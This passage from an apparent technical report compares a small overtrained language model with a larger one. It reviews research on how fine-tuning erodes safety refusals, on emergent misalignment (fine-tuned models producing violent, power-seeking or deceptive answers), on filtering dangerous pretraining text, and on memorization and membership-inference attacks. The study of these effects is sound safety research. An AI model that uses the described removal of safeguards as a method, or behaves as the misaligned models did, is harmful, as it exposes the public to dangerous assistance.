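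If rebound instead depends on the model's capability, a matched pair should show little difference. If it grows with training compute, the 2B model should lose its safeguards faster, since it took more compute to train. The Qwen and TinyLlama results fit either possibility.

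## Model size, training length and the loss of safeguards

One model in a matched pair could be less safe than the other because its safety training was less effective, because further training removes its safeguards more easily, or because it can do more harm once they are gone. Most studies of released models cover only one of these possibilities, and none compares a matched pair.

### How well safety training takes hold

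*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports the closest experiment. The study pretrained models at 20 and 140 tokens per parameter and fine-tuned each one on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples. It then gave each model 100 harmful prompts and had a separate model score the answers from 0 (harmless) to 4.

Weight decay above the usual 0.1 also helped safety training at both ratios, but the researchers compared weight decay settings only within each ratio. Comparing the 1.5-billion-parameter models across ratios would provide little evidence, because the longer-trained one was more capable (61% against 49% on general benchmarks at the usual weight decay). Its learning rate also followed a different schedule and fell to zero, while the other's stopped at a tenth of the peak.

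Two of the models are closely matched in expected loss. The refitted loss formula predicts that the 4B model, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, will end 0.43 above the minimum loss, and that the 1.5B model, trained on 140, will end 0.46 above it. However, the models differ in architecture, training text and learning rate schedule, and the researchers did not compare their safety.

The results do suggest that overtraining could matter indirectly, through the choice of weight decay. In the 1.5B models, the weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss was 0.6 at 20 tokens per parameter but only 0.1 at 140. A developer who tunes for pretraining loss will therefore tend to give an overtrained model weaker weight decay, which makes it learn less from later training. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 in the overtrained model increased its pretraining loss by only 0.012, and the model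 did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

The researchers found that greater plasticity sometimes came with greater loss of earlier abilities, but they did not fine-tune the safety-trained models again to see whether their safeguards lasted.

### Accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning

The effect of ordinary fine-tuning on safety varies widely between studies. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning all the weights of a Llama 3 chat model on 100 harmless instructions raised the success rate of harmful requests to 75.4%. Two versions with extra safety training refused every harmful request before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the success rate was 85.7% for the version with less extra training and 59.6% for the version with more, so more safety training reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Other recently learned abilities declined much less than safety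 did.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found far smaller effects. They fine-tuned four chat models on ordinary tasks using LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They then chose the version of each model that did best at its task and tested it on 1,840 unsafe prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automatic judge classified as harmful. The ratios are calculated from published token counts.

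| Model | Tokens per parameter | Before | After mathematics | After science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9,000 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,900 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9,000 | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,500 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Averaged over all tasks and settings, only the 1B Llama model became more harmful, which fits the idea that small, heavily overtrained models lose their safeguards easily. But Qwen3-4B, which had about as many training tokens per parameter, became much safer, perhaps because its safeguards were weak to begin with. Four models from two families are too few to separate the effects of size, overtraining and initial safeguards.

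The measurements are also unreliable. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often answered safety prompts with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Some reported differences between small and large models may therefore reflect how coherent their answers are. The results also depended on the choice of prompts. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another.

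*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on five models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. After 25,000 tokens of fine-tuning, safety depended mainly on the model. By 400,000 tokens, the fine-tuning method had begun to matter more. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, jailbreaks worked more often as training went on.

Two other methods limited this decline. In inoculation prompting, some training prompts openly ask for bad behaviour, so that the model associates it with being asked. After 800,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B trained this way solved 73.5% of mathematics problems, and jailbreaks succeeded 9.3% of the time. A method that also trains the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones reduced jailbreak success to 8.7%, but the model solved only 60.0% of the problems. Averaged over all training lengths, however, jailbreaks succeeded slightly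 less often after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics (8.5%) than after inoculation prompting (10.1%), so the advantage of inoculation prompting appears only in longer runs.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually fell during the first two passes over the data and then recovered, whereas *Objective Matters* found a steady decline. The two studies may have observed different parts of the same curve, because the 800,000 tokens used in *Objective Matters* amount to less than one pass over the mathematics problems that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used. The studies also used different training settings, which may explain the difference instead.

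The results thus vary more with the fine-tuning method and the way safety is measured than with model size. This evidence is consistent with a moderate effect of overtraining but does not establish one.

### Emergent misalignment and over-long fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour far outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and its answers to unrelated questions began to include violent and power-seeking wishes. They called this emergent misalignment.

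Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, argue that it results mostly from training too long on the narrow task. "Overtrained" in their title means fine-tuned for too long, not pretrained on many tokens per parameter.

They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Since any fine-tuning can lower this score somewhat, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code.

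Only two open models became significantly more misaligned than their copies in both training runs, and three more did so in one run. The table lists these seven cases. Training lasted about 40 steps, and the "last safe step" is the latest saved checkpoint at which the two copies did not differ significantly.

| Model | Run | Increase in misalignment (points) | Last safe step | Share of coding task learned by then |
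|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 1 | 3.06 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 2 | 4.42 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 1.02 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 1.21 | 12 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 2 | 2.29 | 36 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 2.06 | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 1.00 | 32 | 100% |

In five of the seven cases, stopping at the last safe step avoided significant misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Misalignment appeared later than task learning, though not always late in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all of the task by step 8, and the remaining steps mainly made it misaligned. OpenAI does not give customers intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein tried a much lower learning rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

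A checkpoint without a statistically significant difference may still be slightly misaligned, so calling it "safe" somewhat overstates the result. Early stopping also failed in a harder test, in which all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. No model could learn 90% of this task and stay aligned, probably because the advice was so close to the behaviour being measured. The models' tendency to repeat common falsehoods was easier to prevent, and stopping at 90% of the task avoided it in four of six cases.

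### Are larger models more susceptible?

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that larger models became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. In the code experiment, the trend came mainly from models above 200 billion parameters. The smallest models hardly changed.

Qwen3-235B, which was pretrained on only about 150 tokens per parameter, became misaligned, while Qwen3-4B, which was pretrained on 9,000, did not. One would expect the opposite if pretraining length were the main cause of fragility. But Qwen3-235B is also far more capable, and a more capable model may be better at inferring a general character from narrow examples.

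A newer study found no clear relationship with size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and excluded questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they measured

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

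so a behaviour that rises from 10% to 55% of answers has a shift of 0.5, half of the largest possible increase.

The average shift was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B. Four Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models had shifts of about 0.2, while Gemma-4-31B had 0.08 and Qwen3.8-27B almost none. The Qwen3.8-27B result may have more to do with the model's unusual architecture, since the fine-tuning method did not change many of its components.

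This study shows that models with far fewer than 200 billion parameters can become broadly misaligned when trained on data other than insecure code. Insecure code had one of the weaker effects here, which may be why small models seemed immune in Schreiber and Goldstein's study. These results do not refute the correlation they found, because it depended on models above 200 billion parameters and the largest model here has 70 billion.

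The study includes two pairs from the same family, which allow a rough check on training length:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,000 | 0.217 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1,000 | 0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,500 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,100 | 0.197 |

The Gemma models have the same ratio and nearly the same shift. In the Qwen pair, the more overtrained model shifted slightly more. A small effect of overtraining would produce this pattern, but each result comes from a single training run, and the pairs also differ in size and capability.

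Across families, the pattern reverses. Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B shifted the most, although each was trained on at most about 200 tokens per parameter. Ministral's low ratio is hard to interpret because its developers pruned it from a larger model. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points of general ability during fine-tuning, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

### How much harm a model can do without safeguards

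A model that has lost every refusal is dangerous only if it has dangerous knowledge. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated this danger for Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They measured each model's knowledge with multiple-choice biology questions, a proxy for knowledge about weapons, and its compliance with a separate set of harmful requests. They multiplied the two scores to estimate the model's "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference in this estimate before and after the safeguards are removed.

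With safeguards intact, most models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, so the estimate stayed below 0.05 at nearly every size. The 70B model complied more often. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% but hardly changed the models' knowledge. Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the 1B model to 85% for the 405B model, so the safety gap grew with size.

If both of those models complied 95% of the time, their scores would be 0.52 and 0.81. These scores understate the difference between the models, because guessing among four answers gives 25% accuracy. After correcting for guessing, the large model answers about twice as many questions correctly as the small one. Even the corrected comparison is only a proxy, since choosing the right answer to a harmless question is much easier than giving someone useful help with a weapon.

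These results do not isolate the effect of overtraining, because size and capability rise as tokens per parameter fall from about 9,000 in the smallest model to about 40 in the largest. The gap is wider mostly because larger models in a family store more knowledge. This cause largely disappears in a matched pair, where average benchmark scores are equal by design. The larger model may still store more rare facts, which could matter for specialised biology, but its advantage is probably small.

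Removing safeguards by fine-tuning also lowered most models' accuracy on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models. A fragile model might therefore become less useful as it loses its refusals, which would limit the harm it could do. This is poor protection, though, because another method tested, which needs no further training, removed refusals with almost no loss of quality.

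### Filtering dangerous text out of pretraining

Developers can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous information by removing the relevant text from its pretraining data. Someone who later removes the model's refusals would then get little dangerous information from it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered text resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. This was more than ten times what models could resist with the best methods applied after pretraining. The paper also notes that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms.

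In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether filtering works better at larger scale. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For some models, they removed every document that a classifier identified as medical. For others, they hid only the individual medical tokens, which kept more of the useful text.

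Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. The researchers estimated that a 1.8B model trained with medical tokens hidden was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. Removing whole documents instead gave a factor of about 30. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, because their smallest model used only about 900 times less computation than their largest.

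They then trained the filtered models on medical text until the models matched an unfiltered model of the same size. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had learned medicine normally and then gone through unlearning. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with hidden tokens needed 13 times as much retraining as the unlearned model, and the model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much.

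Larger models needed less retraining to catch up, as a share of their pretraining compute. Pretraining compute rises steeply with model size, so the absolute amount of retraining may still have increased. The share fell more slowly for filtering than for unlearning, so filtering's advantage grew with scale.

All these models were trained at the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, so the larger ones also trained on more text. The experiment therefore cannot show whether size or training length strengthened the effect. *Deep Ignorance* does not separate the two either, since its main result comes from models of a single size, 6.9 billion parameters.

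Long training might make an imperfect filter less effective. In the example pair, the 2B model would be trained on ten times as many of the dangerous documents that the filter missed. But the 7B model may learn more from each one. Researchers could test the effect of training length by training models of the same size for different lengths on the same filtered data.

Token filtering and safety training can work together, at least for a subject as distinct as medicine. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8B models to refuse medical questions and answer others normally. The model trained with medical tokens hidden refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents did much worse and refused many ordinary questions too.

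### The risk from the 7B and 2B models

No experiment has shown that the 2B model would lose its safeguards faster than the 7B model. The best reason to expect this is indirect evidence that small models are more sensitive after long pretraining. The evidence from emergent misalignment is mixed, and larger models are sometimes more susceptible. It is reasonable to estimate that the 2B model is somewhat more fragile, but the fine-tuning method could easily matter more than the difference between the models.

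Fine-tuning the 2B model takes 3.5 times less compute per token than fine-tuning the 7B model. Full fine-tuning with the usual optimizer takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 32 gigabytes for the 2B model and 112 for the 7B model, so only the 2B model fits on one 80-gigabyte data-centre chip.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because anyone who can pay to fine-tune the 2B model can probably afford to fine-tune the 7B model as well. With LoRA, their frozen weights take up only about 4 and 14 gigabytes respectively, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran all their experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, on a single rented chip. Cost becomes a barrier only for much larger models. Dombrowski and colleagues could fine-tune models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a server with eight high-end chips, but they needed a compressed version and separate software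 for the 405B model.

The greater practical risk from the 2B model probably comes from the larger number of modified copies in use. Even if copies of both models were equally likely to lose their safeguards, more copies of the small one would be unsafe. Developers can reduce this risk by testing safety after typical fine-tuning as well as before release, and by filtering out dangerous text that the model's users do not need.

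## Memorization of training data

Long training may reduce how much a small model retains of any one document, though it probably also makes the model somewhat more fragile. A large undertrained model has more weights and less training text, so it should memorize more of its training data, including private details and copyrighted passages. The main exception is when the small model's developer ran out of new text and repeated old text.

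### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers use the word "memorization" for three different things:

- Unintended memorization is the information a model holds about its particular training examples, beyond what it learned about language in general.
- Verbatim extraction succeeds when someone gives the model the start of a training text and it produces the exact continuation.
- Membership inference is testing whether a given document was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well.

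Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure unintended memorization in bits. A text with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, and the memorized amount is the number of bits the trained model saves compared with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of language:

memorized bits = log₂ max(p, p_ref) − log₂ p_ref

Here p is the trained model's probability for the text and p_ref is the reference model's. If the trained model predicts the text no better than the reference, the result is zero.

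Take two invented passages of 50 tokens each, a private letter and a standard software licence. The probabilities per token are averages.

| Passage | Reference model, per token | Trained model, per token | Memorized bits | Chance of exact reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private letter | 0.30 | 0.40 | 21 | About 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Software licence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 61% |

Training on the letter clearly affected the weights, but nobody could extract the letter by sampling. The model reproduces the licence word for word more than half the time, although by this measure it has memorized none of that text. A membership test that uses only the model's own loss would rank the licence as more likely to be training text than the letter, and adding the reference model would reverse that ranking.

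Real models show the same disagreement. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ranked texts by how likely they were to be in the training data of a 140-million-parameter model. Of the 1,000 texts ranked most likely, 713 were in the training data. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the chance that it would produce the next 50. Even the easiest training text would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence.

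### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training small models on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorization. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. If a trained model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, it has memorized the other 404 bits.

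Total memorization rose as the dataset grew, then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter across model sizes. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 during training raised the limit only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra precision went unused.

The most a model could memorize per token, on average, is this capacity divided by the number of training tokens, which equals 3.6 divided by the number of tokens per parameter.

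| Model | Training tokens | Total capacity | Ceiling per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 140 billion | 25 billion bits | 0.18 bits |
| 2B, refitted loss formula | 1.4 trillion | 7.2 billion bits | 0.005 bits |
| 2B, original constants | 0.53 trillion | 7.2 billion bits | 0.014 bits |

The large model's memorization ceiling is 13 to 35 times as high as the small one's. These ceilings don't measure how much each model actually memorizes, since both also need their weights for grammar, facts and everything else they can do. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real web text, unintended memorization fell once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, because the model began to learn patterns that many texts share.

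The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter is uncertain. The true capacity could be higher, because training may not find the most efficient way to store data. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) found only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter with random binary sequences, some of which appeared far more often than others. But in both studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size, so the ratio of the two models' capacities does not depend on which estimate is right.

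A low average ceiling on memorization does not prevent a model from memorizing some documents in full. If a token of ordinary text takes about 3 bits to encode, the 2B model's capacity of 7.2 billion bits would be enough to store 2.4 billion tokens word for word, or about 24,000 books of 100,000 tokens. The model could hold many complete works if they took up much more than their share of this capacity, which usually happens when a text is repeated in the training data.

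### Hubble: more text against more parameters

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment to a matched pair. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, each size on both 100 and 500 billion tokens, and each run completed its own learning rate schedule. They then repeated every run with extra text mixed in, including book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not noticeably change the models' general ability.

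On nearly every task, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the 8B model trained on 100 billion when the training data contained the same number of copies of a text. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. When both models were trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8B model memorized more than the 1B model, and memorization appeared after fewer copies.

Published membership inference results cover the two models trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives the AUC of a simple loss-based test. AUC is the probability that the test gives a random training text a higher membership score than a random unseen text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

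| Copies | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In both kinds of text, 16 copies affected the 8B model about as much as 64 copies affected the 1B model, which is one-seventh the size.

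The pair that matters most here is the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens and the 1B model trained on 500 billion. By exact parameter counts, the first had about 12 tokens per parameter, which makes it truly undertrained, and the second about 420. These ratios differ by a factor of 35, the same as in the example pair. Without the inserted text, the two models scored as follows when given five worked examples per test:

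| Test | 8B on 100 billion | 1B on 500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 47% | 40% |
| ARC-Easy | 78% | 72% |
| PIQA | 79% | 76% |
| SciQ | 96% | 95% |
| WinoGrande | 67% | 63% |
| WSC | 39% | 41% |

The large model also did better on the two remaining tests in this set, and scored 40.8 to the small model's 34.2 on a separate collection. The two models are close on some tests but are not matched in capability. The refitted loss formula also predicts different losses for them, 0.37 and 0.44 above the minimum.

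Wei and colleagues compare the memorization of the large undertrained model (8B parameters, 100 billion tokens) and the small overtrained model (1B parameters, 500 billion tokens) only in plots, but their findings imply that the large model memorized more. It memorized more than the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, which in turn memorized more than the small model.

The 8B model's greater capability probably doesn't explain the gap. According to the loss formula, the two models would have had equal loss if the 8B model had trained on only about 41 billion tokens, or the 1B model on about 13 trillion. Either change would have increased the inserted text's share of the 8B model's training data relative to its share of the 1B model's, which should widen the gap.

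A more serious limitation is that the number of copies stayed fixed while the corpus grew. A larger crawl of the web may also contain more copies of the same text. If the 500-billion-token corpus held five times as many copies of a passage, the passage's share of the text would not fall. The 1B model would probably still memorize somewhat less than the 8B model because it is smaller, but long training would no longer widen the gap.

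### Membership inference at compute-optimal ratios

Simple loss-based tests are poor at identifying the training data of models trained on a lot of text for their size. Morris and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of different sizes and measured membership inference with an F1 score, where 0.5 again means chance. The score was 0.96 at about 0.8 distinct tokens per parameter, 0.71 at 3, and 0.55 at 7. They predict that this kind of test will be no better than chance at 100 tokens per parameter or more. By the same trend, it should already be close to useless against the example 7B model at 20 tokens per parameter.

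A stronger test can still detect some training data. Hayes and colleagues used an attack called LiRA, which compares the target model with many reference models trained in the same way on random subsets of the data. About half of the reference models trained on any given document, so the attacker learns what loss to expect when a document was in the training data and when it was not. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each, and usually compared each target with 128 of them.

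Among models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, vulnerability varied irregularly with size, although the researchers had expected it to be roughly equal. The AUC was 0.59 for the 10M model, 0.70 for 85M, 0.69 for 302M, 0.55 for 489M, 0.65 for 604M and 0.55 for the largest. The researchers could not fully explain this variation, though they found that the learning rate schedule had a modest effect. These figures give no reason to think that making a compute-optimal model larger and training it on proportionally more text will in itself make it more or less vulnerable.

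The pattern was much clearer when models of all sizes trained on the same 8.3 million documents. At a given false-alarm rate, the attack found more training documents in each larger model. With about 400 tokens per document, training ranged from over 300 tokens per parameter in the smallest model to about 3 in the largest. The trend is in the direction expected for a matched pair, but the larger models were also more capable, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of either size or tokens per parameter.

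To vary only the amount of text, Hayes and colleagues trained the 140M model for one pass over datasets of 50,000 to 10 million documents. Vulnerability peaked at around 1 million documents, with an AUC of 0.75, and was below 0.7 at both extremes. Adding text therefore reduced vulnerability only beyond that peak. With very little text, one pass may be too short for the model to learn much about any document.

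### One exposure in a heavily overtrained model

The training lengths of these models are far from those of current small models. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, studied OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens, or about 4,000 per parameter. Ai2 then trained it on another 50 billion tokens of selected text while lowering the learning rate to zero. Banaei and colleagues reran this last stage with the same data in the same order, except that they swapped in documents of their own.

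The researchers paired 7,814 documents with others of similar source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair for training. Ai2's original run was an almost perfect reference because it differed only in the replaced text.

Among pairs of previously unseen documents, one exposure to the inserted document raised the average log-probability of its tokens by 0.022, or their probability by about 2%. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is clear. But it varied so much between documents that it rarely revealed whether a particular document had been inserted. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the main test found only 3.8% of the inserted ones, and a refined version that allowed for noise in each document found 8.8%. Without a reference model, the tests did little better than chance.

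This trace is small, at about 0.03 bits per token, but larger than one might expect from the capacity estimate. Spreading 3.6 bits per parameter evenly over 4 trillion tokens gives only about 0.0009 bits per token. A recent document can take up far more than its average share of the capacity, so older ones must take up less.

Checkpoints from the run show that documents inserted near the start of the last stage had kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, while those inserted late had kept 82%. But the early documents had a much higher peak because the learning rate was higher when the model trained on them. The two differences nearly cancelled out, so early and late documents were about equally detectable in the final model.

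Wei and colleagues found a clearer benefit from early placement. By the end of training, their 1B model showed no memorization of text inserted only in the first quarter, while text inserted in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread throughout. Their learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak rather than to zero, which may partly explain the difference. Either way, the overtrained model in a matched pair should forget more of its early documents, since it trains on ten times as much text after them.

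Repeated exposure changed the picture. For scientific papers, the average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32.

| Copies | Average gain per token (nats) | Inserted documents found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The detection rates for repeated documents are rough because each group had only about 100 pairs. Even so, in an already heavily overtrained model, the test began to detect most papers once there were between four and eight copies of each.

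The evidence remained after instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The average effect of one exposure was still 89% of its earlier size, although documents became somewhat harder to tell apart, with the AUC falling from 0.77 to 0.70. All these results come from one model size and from text inserted in the final stage, so they show how much an overtrained model can still memorize but not whether a large undertrained one would memorize more.

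### When a developer runs out of new text

Dilution requires new text, and a developer may not have enough. If only 140 billion suitable tokens exist, the example 2B model would have to train on them at least ten times to match the 7B model after one pass.

The small model would still have the lower memorization ceiling under the capacity estimate, at 0.05 bits per distinct token compared with 0.18 for the large model. But either model may not reach its ceiling, and ten exposures should bring the small model much closer to its own.

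Hayes and colleagues tested repetition directly. A 44M model had an AUC of 0.62 when it trained once on a full dataset and 0.74 when it trained twice on half of it, for the same total number of tokens. In a longer experiment, a 140M model made ten passes over its data, and the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. Repetition made a considerable difference, but some of that rise reflects the training settings, since a 140M model trained for only one pass reached about 0.68.

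Whether this would reverse the small model's advantage depends on whether the number of copies matters more than their share of the training text. Wei and colleagues emphasize the share. Ten passes over 140 billion tokens give each document the same share as one pass, so on this view the 7B model would still memorize more because of its size. But in the ten-pass experiment by Hayes and colleagues, each document's vulnerability rose even though its share stayed constant, so the number of copies must matter too.

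In the Hubble models, a sevenfold increase in size had about the same effect on memorization as four times as many copies, so the 3.5-fold size difference in the example pair might have the same effect as two or three times as many. By this rough estimate, the 2B model would start to memorize more than the 7B model after about three passes if only the number of copies matters, or after 20 to 30 if only their share of the training data matters. Hubble's dilution result rules out the first extreme and the ten-pass experiment rules out the second, so the true figure is probably in between. A developer who repeats the best documents a few times may therefore keep much of the benefit of dilution, but one who makes dozens of passes probably will not.

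Work on repeated data supports the idea that larger models need fewer copies. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters. In every run with repetition, 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a smaller pool of repeated documents. The researchers varied the size of this pool, and the smaller it was, the more often each document was repeated.

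Loss on unseen text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, because a large pool of text repeated a few times is almost as good as new text, and a tiny pool repeated thousands of times can be memorized without using much of the model. Loss peaked at about 1,400 repeats for the 34M model but only 155 for the 344M model. At 155 repeats, the 344M model did no better than one trained without repetition using two thirds of the computation.

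Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the number of repeats that most damaged a model's general ability fell almost in proportion to model size but hardly changed with training length, from 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. They did not measure memorization, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that how many times a model sees a document matters more than the total length of training, at least within that range.

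Long training could also make a model better at memorizing. In the experiments with random binary sequences, as training went on, models needed fewer exposures to memorize a sequence. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences halfway through, the models learned the new set faster than the first. The largest one-layer model memorized some sequences after a single exposure. The researchers suggest that the models had learned a reusable way to tell sequences apart, which let them store new ones more efficiently.

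If this also happens with ordinary text, an overtrained model might memorize late documents more easily than an undertrained one. But these models were trained only on memorization, at a constant learning rate. In OLMo 2 1B, each new document had a smaller effect on the model as the learning rate fell, so any gain in memorization efficiency did not offset the smaller weight updates.

### What distillation might change

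Distillation could either reduce or increase memorization. Suppose the next digit of a private phone number in a training text is 4. Ordinary pretraining pushes the probability of 4 towards 100%. A teacher that has not memorized the number might give every digit a probability of about 10%, and a student trained only to match the teacher would learn to do the same instead of memorizing the number.

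A teacher that has memorized the number would give 4 a high probability and pass that digit on to the student, perhaps more efficiently than the original text would. The student could also pick up details from documents outside its own training data if the teacher reproduces them in generated examples. A student pruned from a larger model, as the small Ministral 3 models were, starts with weights that may already contain some of the text the larger model memorized.

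These predictions follow from how distillation works, but the size of each effect is unclear. Tokens per parameter is therefore an unreliable guide to memorization in a distilled model.

### Privacy and copyright

For privacy, the difference between the two models depends on how much an attacker already knows. In the Hubble model with 8 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, attackers who had the rest of a person's biography could almost always infer a missing detail if the biography had appeared 16 times in the training data. They did much worse with only the person's name. Personal information that appears on many pages is therefore most at risk, and the large undertrained model memorizes it from fewer pages.

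However, the small model's training data would cover more people. With ten times as much distinct text, it might include ten times as many private documents, though the model would memorize each one less well. A person who wants a model to retain nothing about them might prefer the one with less training data, even if it memorizes each document better.

Copyright disputes are often about whether a developer used a whole collection, which is much easier to establish than the use of one document. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs of documents would usually be enough to detect training on a collection in their experiment, even though the model was trained on each document only once. With an ordinary published checkpoint as the reference, the number rises to 87. The comparison texts must also be the same kind of writing as the collection. When they compared 13 scientific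 papers that the model had never trained on with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

Dilution may thus protect a developer against claims about word-for-word copying without hiding which sources went into the model. US courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted text is fair use, and Wei and colleagues note that future decisions could depend on how much a model memorizes. The choice of measure would then matter, because in one of their tests, memorization of news-like passages showed up in the loss after 4 copies but in exact reproduction only after 16.

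Either model can also memorize private records during fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, fine-tuned models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on student essays, invented job applications and medical cases. Memorization kept growing long after the loss on unseen examples had reached its minimum, and it was worse with small datasets. Stopping training at that minimum prevented much of the memorization, but it helped least with rare details that the model could not predict from the rest of the text, and private information tends to consist of such details.

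At that stopping point, model size had no consistent effect. The models came from the Pythia family, in which smaller models were also trained on many more tokens per parameter. An advantage from size could have hidden a disadvantage from tokens per parameter, or the reverse, but neither had a strong effect overall. For an organization that fine-tunes on confidential records, when it stops probably matters more than which of the two models it starts from.

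Removing memorized text from a trained model is difficult. Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods on their 8B model, and each also damaged the model's memory of similar passages it was supposed to keep. Quantization can also bring back material that a model seemed to have forgotten. People in Europe have a legal right to have their personal data erased, which is hard to honour once a small model's weights are on thousands of devices. Developers can do more before training, by removing private details and duplicate documents from the training text.

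## Interpretability of the two kinds of model

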